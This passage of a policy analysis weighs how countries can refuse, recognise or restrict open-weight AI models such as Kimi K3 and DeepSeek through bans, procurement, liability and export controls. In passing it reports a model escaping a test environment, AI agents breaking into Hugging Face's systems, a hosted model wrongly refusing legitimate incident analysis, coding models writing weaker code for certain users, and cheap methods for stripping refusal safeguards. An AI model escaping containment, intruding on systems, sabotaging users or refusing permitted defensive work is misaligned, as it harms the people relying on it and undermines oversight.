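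The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion. By signing a recognition agreement, B risks losing the control it still has over use at home and some of its influence over what developers publish. Once a foreign regulator approves a release, the weights can reach B whether or not it has signed.

### Conditions of membership

Supporters of recognition can answer that an agreement would let strict countries set conditions. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe mutual recognition as a transfer of authority from the country that receives a product to the country it comes from, and say the transfer is always conditional in practice. European drug inspectors had to pass an American assessment before the FDA would rely on them. If authorities had to meet a common standard before their release approvals counted elsewhere, the most lenient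 members would have a reason to improve.

Aviation offers some evidence that this works. In January 2014 the FAA decided that India's aviation authority no longer met international standards, which prevented Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India recruited more inspectors, and the FAA restored India's rating in April 2015.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries whose oversight of AI meets a minimum standard. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Certification could require a country to enforce these bans. A government that did not enforce them would then risk its own access to the market, whereas under most treaties each member is tempted to leave enforcement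 to the others.

In the earlier example, A, B and C might agree that no member may approve a model with an expected harm above 3, so A would have to lower its limit from 5. Conditions could also reduce mistakes. If training and better tests cut each authority's error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance that at least one of ten wrongly approves a dangerous model would fall from 40 percent to just under 10.

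This is a good answer to the claim that recognition must lower standards. But the pressure in Trager and colleagues' scheme comes from controls on goods and chips, which customs officers can stop, and not from any power to refuse weights. Officials would also have to establish that an exporter had used an uncertified model, which is difficult when companies can rename and retrain one. Even if the conditions worked, the benefit would come mainly from the common standard and the threat of losing trade, and countries could have both without treating each other's approvals as their own.

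### States outside the agreement

A common limit of 3 among A, B and C leaves D's limit at 9. Whether that matters depends on what D's developers can build. If chip controls or a lack of skilled people keep them a year behind, models released under D's looser limit reach the members a year later, and the members can use that time to repair their software. If D's developers are as capable as the best elsewhere, the common limit protects the members only from each other's releases.

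The error calculation depends on outsiders in a different way. It includes every authority whose permission a developer can use, so an agreement among five members reduces the number from ten to five only if their developers cannot get approval from an outside authority instead. The members could try to prevent this by controlling exports of unpublished weights, which is easier than controlling published ones. These controls would not stop a developer that was based outside the member countries from the start.

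A country outside the agreement may also require no approval at all, in which case it sets no limit and its error rate doesn't matter. No state appeared to issue release approvals for open weights in early December 2026, so this applies to countries that might join an agreement as well as those that would not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have acknowledged restrictions on open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear procedure exists for deciding when to impose them.

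Outsiders weigh costs and benefits for themselves, and the members can change the balance only with trade, money or diplomacy. If D sells little to the members and makes its own chips, a threat to exclude it will have little effect. Economists have begun to model agreements on standards that leave some countries out. *Agreements on product standards in a three-country model of international oligopoly* (Yanase, Kurata and Lin, 2024), for example, adds a non-member to Costinot's analysis. An outsider's low standard for physical goods affects the members mainly through trade, but an outsider that publishes weights affects them even if they do not trade with it.

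Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open models, including Kimi K3, and Huawei says its chips can run the latest version. An agreement between the United States, Europe and Japan would not bind those companies, so its members would still face whatever models Chinese officials allowed the companies to publish.

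## The case that countries can still refuse a model at home

Chinese officials can let Moonshot publish a model, but the American government still decides whether Amazon may offer it in the United States and whether federal agencies may buy products built on it. Some writers think controls like these let a country refuse an open-weight model in the sense that matters most, by keeping most people and companies in the country from using it. They accept that the files will be somewhere on the internet.

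### A ban that leaks

MacCarthy (2026) makes this argument most directly in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to test highly capable models whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights, and to ban those that fail. He argues that people would have to download a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. A ban would make ordinary businesses about as unwilling to use the model as they are to use stolen credit card data.

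Tony Peng, an AI reporter, says an American ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers" because attackers abroad would download the files. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that a gun ban would leave guns only to outlaws. He replies that governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, even though some people break those laws. Pirated films are a closer comparison than guns, because someone has to make or smuggle each illegal gun, while one copy of a film or a model can supply everyone who wants it.

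MacCarthy and Peng disagree less than they seem to. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach servers, companies and customers abroad, and he looks to cooperation with China to deal with them. He does want to stop the law-abiding companies Peng mentions from using a model that fails a safety test, because he thinks it is dangerous in their hands too. He cites a report by security researchers that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems. A company that let such a model operate its software could do damage without meaning to. The value of a ban that some people can evade therefore depends on how much of the harm comes from people who would obey it.

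### Download platforms and cloud companies

A law against distributing a model binds the sites that offer it for download if they have staff, money or customers in the country. In July 2025 Civitai, an American site for sharing image-generating models, blocked visitors from Britain rather than comply with the country's Online Safety Act. Engineers often write software that downloads a model from Hugging Face by name, so a similar block by Hugging Face would inconvenience them.

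People can get around such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, and anyone with the files can upload them elsewhere. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai removed models that users had built to imitate real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Those files were small, though, and few sites would distribute K3's 1.56 terabytes for free. Banning a very large model from the main platforms might therefore work better, at least until users began sharing the files among themselves, as they do with films.

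A hosting ban applies to companies that sell access to a model and can also cover those that rent out processors. Companies that sell access know which models they offer and could drop one in a day, while those that rent out processors generally don't look at what their customers run. A ban would therefore remove the cheapest and easiest way to use a large model, but people could still run it on private servers or use it through foreign hosts.

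The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asks how a ban on Chinese open models would treat an American company that runs one on local servers, a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. The second case already exists. Anysphere built the main model of its coding tool, Cursor, on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A programmer who uses Cursor may therefore be using a model derived from a Chinese one without having downloaded anything Chinese. A ban that covers derivatives would require officials to trace which models they were built from, while developers could avoid a ban that excludes derivatives with a little retraining.

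### App stores and the refusals of DeepSeek

Apple and Google control which apps most people can install on their phones, and both companies obey national regulators. But a chatbot's app only connects the user to the developer's hosted service, so removing the app leaves the weights available to download. Most national actions against DeepSeek in 2025 had this limit.

| Government | Date | What it restricted | Did it reach the weights? |
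|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | DeepSeek's processing of Italians' data, and so its app and hosted service | No |
| Australia | February 2025 | DeepSeek's products, app and website on federal government systems | Only on those systems, if at all |
| South Korea | February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app | No |
| Germany (Berlin's data protection commissioner) | June 2025 | Nothing directly, but it reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful | No |
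| United States | July 2026 | DeepSeek's products, and others' products built with them, in civilian agencies | Yes, in government work |

Italy's data protection authority issued an order against DeepSeek on 30 January because it found the company's answers about what data it collected, and where it kept them, inadequate. The order concerned DeepSeek's handling of data, and the authority never ruled on the model itself. It did not apply to Microsoft, which was already offering DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers, and a model running in Microsoft's data centre need not send anything to DeepSeek. South Korea's regulator had similar concerns, and new downloads of the app were suspended there, but existing users could keep using it and anyone could use the website.

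Governments can go further against an app. In 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok while its Chinese parent owned it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app for almost four weeks, until the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. But unlike TikTok, a downloaded model can work without its owner's servers.

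### What governments buy

Purchasing rules bind public bodies and the companies that sell to them. The American order against DeepSeek is the strongest example so far, and Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) sets out its terms. The Department of Homeland Security issued the order on 24 July but did not publish it until 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and must remove both from their systems. Many contractors must also find out whether they or their subcontractors have used such products in government work, and report any they find within three business days. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, but the civilian one covers more, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders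 Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

The order can cover the weights because a government can ask its suppliers what their products contain. As worded, it would presumably require an American agency to exclude Rakuten AI 3.0, the Japanese model built on DeepSeek V3. But the order names only DeepSeek, so an agency could switch to Kimi. It also does not apply to companies that do no government work.

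Congress has considered closing the first gap. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese companies. The section would also cover models that others substantially derive from these, either by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the weights or by training on their outputs. A separate House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply to the whole federal government. Neither bill was law in mid-October.

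Suppliers can report only what they know about. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded, in a joint report with the House committee on China, that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that "much of that use is hard to track". The committees compare the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Another House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. Huawei antennas were easier to find than the models are, because engineers could inspect the masts. The committees want to extend the DeepSeek restrictions to other Chinese models and remove those models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, Yeni Şafak reports.

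### Liability

A government can also leave a model legal and make the companies that deploy it pay for the harm it does. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer who gives away open-source software outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds that software into a product is liable for the product's defects. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool could therefore sue its maker in Europe without finding the model's developer in Beijing.

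The threat of a lawsuit makes companies with assets to lose more careful about which models they use and how, but it has little effect on fraudsters. In 2025, the White House considered a stricter version, an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

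### Market access in the European Union and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require changes. Under Article 93, it can also restrict a model's availability in the Union, withdraw the model or recall it. It can fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover providers based outside Europe, but a provider that earns nothing there has little reason to pay a fine.

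The Commission cannot recover copies that people have already downloaded, but its guidelines deal with part of this problem. If a developer excludes the Union from a model's distribution, as some do through territorial licences, a company that still builds the model into a product for Europeans counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. However, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that threshold, so there may be no provider answerable for the altered copy. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge them.

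China has had a domestic gate of this kind for longer. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China that the service meets the state's content rules. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that foreign developers must meet the same condition. The rules do not cover a company's internal use, so Chinese engineers can work with foreign weights from mirror sites, but a company needs official approval to turn those weights into a public chatbot. China's example shows that a country can strictly control public AI services even when it cannot keep foreign weights out. However, its officials screen mainly for political content, and someone planning an attack would not apply for approval.

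### American bans that officials considered

The United States has repeatedly considered broader restrictions. Axios reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department discussed adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations, and drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all these plans.

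The release of K3 in July 2026 revived proposals to restrict Chinese models in the US. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all Chinese ones. An industry letter against restrictions had 179 signatories, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later. The administration's unpublished review framework leaves out open models, so it did not settle whether to restrict them. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called restrictions on Chinese models "an access and procurement fight" that was still under separate negotiation. As of mid-October, Zhou found no commercial ban and no new listing of the developers.

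The Entity List would have been an awkward tool anyway, because it mainly limits what people may supply to a listed company. On its own, it doesn't forbid an American to download a file the company has given away. Just Security calls using export controls on imports "puzzling". A listing would still frighten corporate lawyers. One of Axios's sources described the real pressure on Chinese models as "slower and more durable" than a ban, and pointed to procurement rules, threats of listing and public campaigns against American users.

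A general ban would also face a constitutional challenge. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*, thinks a ban is impossible because the weights are freely available, and says it could also raise free-speech issues. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but that a restriction on open release could count as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published. Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and advises lawmakers to include speech protections in any licensing system. The government has much more freedom to choose what it buys, which may be why American restrictions have gone furthest in purchasing.

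### Whether refusals change what people use

No published study appears to measure how use of an open-weight model changes after a country refuses it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites an American government finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. The actions against DeepSeek barely restricted downloads, so this growth doesn't show that bans fail.

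Figures for the app can also mislead by overstating the effect of a suspension. By one analytics company's count, DeepSeek's daily users in South Korea fell from about 190,000 on 28 January 2025 to about 75,000 two days later. The regulator did not get downloads suspended until mid-February. A comparison of January with March would therefore make the suspension look responsible for a drop that had mostly happened earlier.

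A better study covers a block on a hosted service. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI block ChatGPT there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while people in Italy made more use of tools for evading internet blocks. If skilled users can get around a block on a hosted service within a week, they should find it even easier to get a model file.

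Most people are less determined to get around a block than programmers working to a deadline. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied British internet users after courts ordered providers to block pirate film sites. Blocking only The Pirate Bay in 2012 did not increase legal film viewing, because users went to other pirate sites. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, affected users increased their use of paid streaming by roughly 7 to 12 percent. This supports MacCarthy's claim that a ban can change ordinary behaviour even if some people evade it, but the effect was modest and required blocking many sites at once.

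Those viewers also had a legal substitute, but companies that use Chinese models may not have a good one. The House Homeland Security Committee found that no American open-weight model could compete at the price and performance customers want. Open Source For You reports that some Chinese services cost about $0.18 per million tokens, against roughly $4 for comparable American models. With a price gap that wide, a refusal would cost businesses more, and more of them would look for a way around it.

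### Which harms a refusal reduces

Refusing a model at home works best against harm to the model's own users and their customers. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, found that Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt presented the user as part of the American government, though it had no proof that anyone had intended this. An agency that cannot buy such a model will not install the code it writes. Similarly, a clinic that cannot buy a model that gives bad medical advice will not rely on that advice. These organisations mostly obey the law, and a government can find them.

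The gates are less effective against residents who deliberately harm other residents. They discourage people who act on impulse or lack technical skill, but a determined criminal can still get a copy.

Refusing a model at home does almost nothing to prevent attacks from abroad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in July 2026 when he denied that his company wanted a ban on open-weight models. Stopping American businesses from using them "does nothing to address this risk", he wrote, because the people who would carry out cyber or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic would have gained from a ban on its cheaper competitors, which makes the statement more credible. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, and says the testing would have to be global to work.

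A ban can also weaken a country's defences. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face first asked a hosted American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model wrongly flagged the request as a hacking attempt and refused. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, and Just Security reports that this worked. If American law had banned GLM 5.2, Hugging Face would have lost that help during the attack.

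How much a refusal helps therefore depends on the mix of harms. As an invented example, suppose a model would cause 100 units of harm a year in country B, and that B's gates prevent 80 percent of the harm to users, 30 percent of the harm from residents' misuse and none of the harm from attacks abroad. If the three kinds account for 60, 15 and 25 units, the total falls from 100 to 47.5. If they account for 10, 10 and 80, it falls only to 89. A country that mainly fears an epidemic or an attack on its power grid is in the second position, and refusing the model at home will not make it much safer.

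### Controls that could reach attackers abroad

To affect a foreign attacker, a government needs some control over what the attacker uses. Khawam thinks export controls can still provide it if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Processors are an obvious candidate because K3 needs so many of them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would restrict how data centres outside the United States rent out remote access to advanced American chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule had not yet taken effect on 18 November.

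Earlier controls covered exports of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, and the new rule is meant to stop those companies from renting the same chips elsewhere. That could slow the training of the next model like K3. The rule seems less likely to catch a gang that rents 32 processors for a weekend under the name of an ordinary business. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers are getting better results from less computing power, and that chip controls did not prevent DeepSeek from building competitive models. As models become cheaper to run, restricting processors will give governments less control over who uses the models.

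According to another article from Just Security, export controls on the models themselves would do little about misuse at home and would end open access, because developers would have to check who their customers were.

MacCarthy would counter the threat from foreign attackers by using the home market as leverage over developers. If the United States admitted only models that had passed its tests, a Chinese developer seeking American customers would have a reason to submit its model before publishing the weights. Moonshot might well do so, since it sells access to K3. The incentive works only on developers with sales to lose, and only if they need approval before publication. If they could publish first and apply later, attackers could already have the weights by the time a model failed.

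### Where a foreign approval still has an effect

Suppose country A has approved the release of K3, and a hospital in country B wants to buy a diagnostic tool built on it. If B recognises A's approval, B's cloud companies can host the model and the hospital can buy the tool without a second review. If the tool injures a patient, the tool's maker may be able to cite the approval in court. Recognition would therefore affect how many patients in B encounter the model.

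B could also reverse this decision. If its officials found a serious flaw in K3 six months later, they could order the cloud companies to stop offering it and the hospital to stop using it. Some copies would remain on private servers, but most hospitals would comply. For this kind of use, B has roughly the same protection that lets it rely on foreign drug inspectors, provided the agreement lets B suspend recognition without A's consent.

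Recognition makes no difference to a gang abroad that wants to attack a hospital in country B. The gang can use the model without B's approval, so withholding approval gives B no power over the gang.

A's approval may also be poor evidence that B's hospital should use the model, since a model could be harmless enough to publish and still be bad at medicine. An authority deciding whether a developer may publish weights has to ask what the worst users anywhere could do with them. The hospital needs to know whether the tool gives accurate advice in its patients' language and keeps their records private.

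## The case that open releases should not wait for foreign consent

If a country cannot keep a published model out, no foreign government can take the model away from it either. Many technology companies and some researchers therefore see publication across borders as mostly a benefit. They want developers to be free to publish weights unless there is strong evidence of danger, and they would not require other countries to agree first.

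### Who wants open release by default

In July 2026, when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, two groups of companies wrote open letters defending open weights. The first came from the Little Tech Association on 22 July, on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It asked the government to apply safeguards to a model's abilities, users and deployment rather than to its publication, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

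The second letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared two days later on a Microsoft site. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, when it had 25 signatories. More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed. OpenAI, Google and Amazon joined late, and Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced models without training their own, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let many outsiders look for flaws. They admit that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Many signatories also make money from open models. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* points out that Nvidia sells the hardware, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and the venture capital firms back startups that cannot afford the leading hosted models.

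The think-tank commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) makes a similar case. It compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation in the United States.

The letter and the commentary are about American policy and don't discuss whether a release should require other countries' consent. But their reasons count against a foreign veto at least as much as against a domestic ban, because a foreign government has little reason to consider benefits to another country's citizens.

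### Independence for countries without their own laboratories

The American order that shut down Fable 5 in June also cut off customers in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey call open weights a hedge that no producer's government can switch off. They cite projections that training a single leading model will cost one to three billion dollars by late 2027. They roughly estimate that a country could spend tens to low hundreds of millions to build the capacity to run open models for its government and critical infrastructure, and less than ten million to adapt a model to a national language.

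Some governments already back models built on Chinese open weights. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, and a model that the laboratory Abeja built with Japanese government money are both based on Alibaba's Qwen, Homeland Security Newswire reports. Two days after the June order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own Qwen-based model, according to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law.

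*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) extends the argument to the Global South. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offer the processors that AI needs. Gomes expects that if rich countries restricted open models without offering a replacement, users elsewhere would turn to unofficial copies, foreign hosted services, or suppliers outside Western rules.

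The evidence for this displacement is thin. Gomes relies partly on a survey in which 69 percent of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their employers had banned. That is weak evidence of how countries would respond to a restriction on model files.

The independence is also incomplete, because a country that has downloaded K3 can keep it but has no claim on the next model. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access, possibly including a ban on public release. The ministry proposed its export controls three months later. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, written for the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri treats the draft controls as a possible shift in China's long support for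 open models.

Consultation on China's draft export controls ran until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Indian companies that use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models can keep running the files they have, but may need Beijing's permission to get better models.

Another article in Lawfare compares free weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia came to depend on the network, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain its bargaining position. A model creates less dependence than a phone network because its owner can replace the file in a day, though retraining staff and rebuilding products around another model takes longer. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies and the machines to run them, rather than rely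 on a download site.

### Competition and research

Open models have given the leading American companies cheaper rivals. According to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, Chinese models, most of them open, handled close to 60 percent of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026, nearly three times their share in January. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

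Requiring foreign consent could suppress this competition. If Moonshot needed American permission to publish, American officials would be ruling on a product that undercuts OpenAI and Google. A government that protects its own industry by refusing to certify a foreign aircraft closes only its own market, but a veto on publication would keep the weights from users in every country.

Researchers also need weights for work they cannot do through a hosted service. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined the internal activity of 13 open chat models and found that, in each model, a single pattern largely controlled whether it refused a request. When they erased the pattern, the models stopped refusing. The finding helps explain how safeguards work and why they fail, but it also gave everyone a way to remove them with little computing power.

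### What inspection of the files can show

Once weights are public, any government can examine the model it is worried about. A European aviation engineer who wants to read a test report on an American aircraft needs a manager's approval and gets the report from the American authority. By contrast, a regulator in Kenya can test K3 without asking Moonshot or the Chinese government. Its staff can retrain the model to see how dangerous it becomes, and can repeat a test on the same file a year later, whereas a provider may change a hosted model between tests.

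The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which outsiders can read for mistakes. The comparison overstates how well outsiders can check a model, because nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and see what they will do. Inspectors mostly have to run the model and watch, so they may miss behaviour that appears only in circumstances they did not think to test.

Governments can also do much of this before publication. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. A developer could go further and give a few governments the weights in confidence. Britain might well get such access and Kenya probably would not, so publication still matters to smaller states. But if Kenya's regulator finds a serious danger in published weights, it can only warn people. Being able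 to inspect a model makes up for being unable to refuse it only when a warning can reduce the danger, such as when hospitals have time to fix a software flaw.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Supporters of open release usually ask about marginal risk, since almost any capable tool can do some harm. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford brought the idea into policy in December 2023, when, according to ComplexDiscovery, they urged officials to compare an open release with closed models and with older technology such as web search. NTIA's July 2024 report for the US Commerce Department reached a compatible conclusion. It advised the government to monitor the evidence without restricting open weights for the time being, but left room for restrictions if the evidence changed.

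Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure in 2024. Applied to the fear that a new model will help criminals break into hospital networks, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what they would use the model for.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens already, with the tools attackers have.
3. Consider how well existing defences work against it.
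4. Look for evidence of how much the new model adds.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospital systems and 10 percent succeed, which gives 100 break-ins. After the release, attacks are easier, so criminals make 1,500 attempts and 12 percent succeed. The total rises to 180, so the marginal risk is 80 break-ins a year. An evaluator who measured only the success rate would have predicted an increase of 20. If hospitals then use the same model to repair their software and cut the success rate to 9 percent, the total falls to 135 and the marginal risk to 35.

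The procedure does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk of cyberattack, but they found real added risk from open image models that people used to make sexual images of others without consent.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The British tests of July 2026 put two leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. For general abilities, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind on average. K3 came closer on one broad measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests. It scored 57, three points below the best closed model of the time and six above the previous open leader, GLM-5.2. Developers have since released newer models of both kinds, so the gap may have changed.

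In the joint British and American assessment, K3 was much further behind on difficult cyber tasks. The table gives the results as Woodward and Rogoyski report them.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws, out of 41 in a browser component, on which the model achieved the most severe kind of exploit | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
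| Attacks on that network completed, out of ten | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have had less help from those models than the table implies.

Such a lag shows that some developer had the ability months earlier, but attackers may not have had it. Some attackers do get past a provider's controls. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. But Anthropic detected the campaign on its own systems, and DeepSeek or Moonshot could not do the same for a model that attackers had downloaded and were running themselves.

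The lag does give defenders some time. If closed models can find a flaw six months before open ones, software makers can repair it before most criminals can find it. This helps only the organisations that install the repairs, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that models are already finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

An evaluator should judge a new open release mainly by comparing it with the best model people can already download. The previous best open model scored 24 percent on a test of writing exploits and K3 scored 32 percent, so on that measure K3 added eight percentage points to what anyone could run without supervision. A developer that published an equally good model a month later would have added almost nothing.

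This baseline rises with each release. If officials allowed any model that added no more than two units of risk, ten developers could each add one unit in turn, and the total would rise by ten without any model failing the test. Officials could also measure each model against a fixed date, such as the start of 2024, but that would only show how far the risk had already risen.

### When a small improvement matters a great deal

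The added risk may also jump suddenly. Suppose an attack requires five separate steps and a model gives its user a 50 percent chance of completing each one. The whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If a better model raises the chance at each step to 80 percent, the attack succeeds about 33 percent of the time.

Similarly, in the assessment of K3, the strongest closed models got about 1.7 times as far through the simulated network as K3 did but finished the attack six or seven times as often. An official could not tell from a lag in months, or from a gap of three points on a general index, that the next open model was about to cross such a threshold.

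Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries most about such a threshold in biology. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, he denied wanting a ban and agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". But he rejected the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case.

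The mandatory testing he wants would treat open and closed models alike and exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models are riskier, without the rules assuming an answer beforehand. A closed model that can help design a virus might pass because its provider can block the relevant requests, while an open one with the same abilities fails because its users can remove the safeguards. Open developers could therefore fail more often, and Anthropic would benefit from that. The American review framework avoids this outcome by exempting open weights from testing.

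### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, supports open weights but accepts that a government should sometimes stop a release. He once wanted something like the FDA for software. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) explains why he no longer thinks drug approval is the right approach: regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose AI model has too many. He prefers the way governments regulate cars, with separate rules for manufacturers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol. For AI, he would place duties on model developers, download sites, companies that build products and people who misuse them.

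He would let a government block publication only if it had clear evidence for a yes to both of two questions:

- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people already have?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, and not just move access to another country or another channel?

Buytaert defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparably systemic, which excludes fraud and ordinary product failures. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had reached this level, but he believed one eventually would. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, raises a question much like his second, which is whether restricting one provider controls an ability or merely determines who can get it easily.

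The most serious objection to Buytaert's test is that he asks for clear evidence about a decision nobody can reverse. Officials who are unsure whether a drug is dangerous can let it onto the market and watch for harm, but waiting for clear evidence about a model means allowing its publication, and the evidence may then be an epidemic. The objection applies more strongly to the letter's signatories. Buytaert would let a government act on a test result, while they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which for a published model could mean acting only after people had been hurt.

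Making releases easier to undo cannot fully answer the objection for those who value open weights for independence. A Japanese company wants a model that no government can withdraw, but such a model also stays available to attackers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping weights open for less capable systems and withholding them for the most capable tier. Özcan and colleagues also favour tiers, with access based on demonstrated safety. China may be moving the same way. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect it to release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive within the country.

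Tiers work only if officials can tell which one a model belongs in. The Wire China's article warns that some judgements may be wrong without reliable measurements, and that an open model spreads everywhere if it falls below a badly set threshold.

### What this view implies for mutual recognition

If the supporters of open release are right, most models need no release approval, so there would be no approval for other countries to recognise. A country could still decide what its own hospitals and agencies buy. Some supporters might welcome an agreement in which countries promised not to bar local companies from hosting a published model unless there was evidence that it was dangerous. That would resemble the older trade treaties, which were meant to open markets, but B would be giving up some control over which models can be hosted within its borders in return for access to models it can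 already download.

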